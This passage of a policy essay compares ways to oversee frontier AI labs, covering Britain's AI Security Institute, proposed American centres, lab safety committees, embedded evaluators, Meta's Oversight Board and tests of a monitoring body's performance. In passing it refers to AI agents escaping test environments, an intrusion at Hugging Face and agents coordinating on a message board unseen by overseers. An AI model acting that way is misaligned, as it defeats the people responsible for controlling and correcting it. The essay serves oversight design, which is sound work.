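Yet AISI has done far better. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, has access agreements with the major developers and employs over 100 technical staff. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

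Its budget is also settled for several years. DSIT plans to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about a sixth less than the £66 million did. That is a modest cut, and managers who know their budget four years ahead can hire people who would turn down a one-year contract.

Much of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) influence comes from its people. AISI says that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser and used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Such ties help a warning reach the right people, but they could also make staff slower to criticise former colleagues. AISI's account of its own failed cybersecurity test is some evidence of candour. Its access to models still depends on the labs' consent, and its place in government depends on ministers'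 support, which a new government could withdraw within a week.

### Rebuilding the American centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger centre called CAISI+. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a computing facility secure enough to hold models' weights, and would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The law would make the director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and to call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

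These powers would get a warning to the president quickly, but they would not protect a director whom the president wanted to remove. American courts have been narrowing Congress's ability to protect executive branch officials from removal. Congress could instead put a monitoring body in its own branch, beside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. However, Congress could later withdraw its support. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies, and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding.

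The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, would write CAISI into law. The commerce secretary would still appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Private verifiers licensed by the government would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year.

Hyperdimensional supports private auditors because they can pay more than the civil service, buy computing power faster and win the trust of foreign governments that would doubt an American agency. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues instead that because there are only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. Having so few labs does make it harder for a private auditor to stay independent, because an auditor paid equally by five labs would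 lose a fifth of its income if one left, and each lab knows this. The problem would be smaller if the labs paid into a common fund and a public agency chose which auditor assessed each lab.

A compromise might be a private laboratory with long-term public funding, like the ones that design America's nuclear weapons. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes one under the Commerce Department. The laboratory could hire more flexibly than a government office, but its sponsor could still decide what it studied.

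### Who can overrule a lab's safety committee

A warning body inside a lab has little trouble getting access, but someone in the company can usually overrule it, replace it or rewrite its rules.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust's main power is to elect a majority of the company's directors, rather than to make decisions about particular models. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* objects that the trust's governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override it in ways few people understand. The company can also change the policy that its safety staff apply. In February 2026, as Wallsten notes, it dropped a promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure.

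OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. Under the company's October 2025 restructuring, the committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, and it can stop the release of a model. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Below the committee is an advisory group of employees, whose advice management can reject, though the directors can reverse management's decision. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so the company's own directors were largely the ones checking it. The power to stop releases would also have done little about internal tests such as those that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

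A body may also have the formal power to make a decision but be unable to uphold it. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was reinstated within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. A safety committee that wants to stop a valuable model should expect similar pressure, and would be in a stronger position if it had already published its grounds for stopping one.

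Google DeepMind's frontier safety policy assigns reviews to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. Executives can overrule the councils, and the executives answer to Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

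A small scenario unit can work well under these conditions, because its staff mainly need to know the lab's systems and the lab gives up little by following its advice. It is harder to trust a lab to monitor itself, because its monitors may have to report something that delays a product.

### Outsiders with a desk in the lab

Embedded evaluators are an attempt to combine a lab employee's access with an outsider's independence. The heads of several AI companies called for them after the incidents of summer 2026. On 18 September more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the NSA, set out what that should mean in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has five conditions:

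1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Labs do not own them, do other significant business with them or tie their pay to what they find.
2. A lab takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the lab's board without a filter. The lab may remove details only to protect certain interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a fixed time.
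4. A lab does not sue evaluators or otherwise retaliate for unflattering findings, and their funding is safe if they make some.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet by contract, because a lab can always decline to renew. A fund that paid evaluators several years in advance would help them more than a lab's promise to renew.

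On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with "embedded assessors" from four organisations. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much narrower than the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches its assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

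OpenAI's representatives answered that assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, that they can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Starting small is reasonable, and four organisations are better than one. But the rule about employees could stop the most useful conversations. The two employees who told executives about poor monitoring before the intrusion might well have wanted to tell an outsider, but they would have been very unlikely to do so if the outsider had to inform the company first. Similarly, an assessor who could search internal messages might have learned of the agents' message board in May, whereas one who tested models within a narrow remit probably would not have.

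The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would instead put government evaluators inside the labs. Labs could not choose or remove them, much like the inspectors at a nuclear plant. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. An agency would also have to employ the evaluators. If CAISSI did so in its current form, they might see everything in the lab but not be allowed to publish it.

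### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has almost the opposite strengths to OpenAI's assessors. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Board's co-chairs recall that Facebook, as Meta then was, faced a crisis of trust in 2018 over privacy and election interference. It responded by creating a board of outside experts to review its decisions on which posts to remove. The company put $130 million into a trust and cannot take the money back, nor can it dismiss members for decisions it dislikes. The Board publishes its decisions with reasons. Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but it only has to respond to the Board's advice on general policy.

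The Board's access is much weaker. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it sent the company 46 questions, and Facebook refused to answer seven. The Board also could not make Meta consult it on large changes. In January 2025, Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and three months later the Board criticised the company for acting hastily.

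The Board's members think AI companies can learn from it. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel 2026), by Board member Suzanne Nossel, assesses what AI oversight would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. A lab would do the equivalent by handing over money and powers before it knows which decision it will regret. Tech Policy Press cites Nossel's criticism that Anthropic's constitution for Claude has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. It recommends independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons.

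*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, is more critical. It argues that the Board has consistently avoided the hardest questions and given no useful measure of its impact. In the Trump case, for instance, the Board ruled that an indefinite suspension was wrong but left Facebook to choose the right penalty.

An AI ombudsman could be funded by a trust and publish its reasons, as the Board does. A monitoring body could not rely on the same arrangement, because the evidence of an escaping agent is in records that the lab controls, whereas anyone can read a disputed post. Meta and OpenAI both opened themselves to outsiders soon after a scandal, which suggests that the time to ask for more is just after one. Legislators and evaluators should therefore have their terms drafted before the next scandal.

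### Keeping the monitors apart from the builders

If a government built advanced AI, it would have the access of a lab and the secrecy of an intelligence agency, and outsiders would see very little. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. In its design, one team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, and separate teams would manage the risks. Another division would prepare response plans for scenarios such as the theft of a model's weights, an attack by another country or a power grab from inside. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse major steps.

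Separating monitors from the people who manage a risk is sensible because those people have a reason to report that they are managing it well. NASA's booster managers, for example, waived their own launch constraint six times. But separate monitors learn of problems later than the engineers who work with a model. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the engineers to report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list, and whenever "effective compute" (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) has grown by a set factor.

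Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. A 100-fold increase between two models would therefore require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. The level at which engineers must report a capability should be well below the level at which work must stop, so that the monitors have time to think.

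Urgent news needs a faster route, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Monitors who are separate from the builders on the organisation chart can still lose every argument if the same official appoints both groups and wants the project to finish first. A board whose authority comes from Congress would help, provided its members were not also the project's keenest supporters.

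### One office or three?

Housing the scenario unit, the monitoring body and the ombudsman together would cost less. They would share technical staff, and a monitor who wondered why an indicator was on the list could ask the person who wrote it. One director with 60 people would also get calls returned more easily than three directors with 20 each. The failure to connect warnings held in different offices was a large part of what went wrong before 9/11 and again at OpenAI.

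The risk is that people who share an office come to share assumptions. Suppose each of three bodies misses 30% of dangers. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same danger only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose that a common assumption, such as "an escaped model will rent computers", blinds all of them to 20% of dangers, and that each independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each body still misses 30% overall:

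0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

But the chance that all three miss the same danger is now much higher:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

No performance review of a single body would reveal this, because each looks exactly as good as before.

The ombudsman has the best case for a separate office. It is supposed to catch what the other bodies have not imagined, and its staff would find that harder if they spent every day with the scenario writers. It also has to hide who made a report from the monitors, who will want to ask that person more questions.

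The scenario unit and the monitoring body have more to gain from sharing an office, because the scenario unit supplies the monitoring body's list of indicators. The main danger is that urgent monitoring work would crowd out scenario writing, much as collecting intelligence crowded out warning at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center. A joint office should therefore give the scenario writers their own budget and forbid its director to temporarily assign them to other work except in a declared emergency. Every year it could also pay a few outsiders who have not seen the scenarios to write their own, and compare the two sets.

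A country with several frontier labs could reasonably create a joint scenario and monitoring office by law, with evaluators stationed in each lab, and appoint an ombudsman who answers to parliament. Each lab would keep its own small scenario unit. A monitoring office in another country is also worth having. When CAISI went quiet in 2026, AISI was still testing American models, and a friendly government could not have stopped it from publishing.

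### What the year 2000 left to show

A warning body that works well may have no visible results. In the 1990s, much of the world's software stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent $300 billion or more finding and repairing the affected programs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

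Sceptics fairly pointed out that Italy and South Korea had spent much less than the United States or Britain and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries relied less on old, custom-made software and could install fixes suppliers had already developed for other customers. Both sides were probably partly right, and some of the money was wasted on systems that would have been fine.

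The quiet New Year could not show whether the repairs had been necessary, but other evidence could. Before the date, engineers had set the clocks forward on test systems, and some of the systems failed. A few faults were also missed and never repaired. One caused a program at a Sheffield laboratory to miscalculate mothers' ages, and 154 pregnant women received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

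A monitoring body can collect the same kind of evidence. Suppose it persuades a lab to close a gap in a test environment. Before discarding the old version, the lab could rebuild it on machines with no outside connection and run the model in it 20 times. If the model gets through the gap in four of the runs, the body has a record of what it prevented. If the model never gets through, the repair may have been unnecessary, and the body should record that too.

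Years without a disaster are, on their own, weak evidence that a monitoring body works. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 5% a year without monitoring, and a good body would halve it. Three quiet years would then be 86% likely with a useless body and 93% likely with a good one. A legislator who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 52% confident after those three years that the body was good, and only 56% confident after ten quiet years. A disaster within the first three years would lower that confidence to 34%, which is a better reason to hold an inquiry than to close the body immediately.

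This is a problem for sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Most major provisions of the Great American AI Act, including the one that establishes CAISI, would expire after three years, according to the Cato Institute. Three years is long enough to hire staff and negotiate access but too short to judge much else, and good candidates may turn down a job that might end so soon. The Federation of American Scientists suggests five years for CAISI+, with a review by the GAO after three and a separate study of its scientific quality by the National Academies. This is better because legislators would have the review before they voted. They could also let funding continue until the vote, so that the body did not close just because parliament was too busy to hold one.

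An endowment removes the annual argument about money. Wallsten wants an irrevocable one for the Technology Policy Institute's proposed centre, so that the donor cannot influence the research. The centre would need $300 million to meet its $12 million budget by spending 4% of the endowment each year. But it would be hard to close if it became useless. That risk is tolerable for a small group of scholars, but a body with the right to read labs' records should have to justify itself from time to time.

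The outside reviewers need a measure of performance that does not depend on a disaster, and they could get one by planting signals. With the agreement of a few people at a lab, a reviewer might create an administrator account that belongs to nobody, or have an actor send the ombudsman a vague but worrying report, and then count the hours until somebody asks about it. Ten such tests a year, spread across several labs, would show more about how well the body works than any number of quiet months. If the body noticed only two of the ten signals, its managers could not cite the absence of a catastrophe as proof that it was working.
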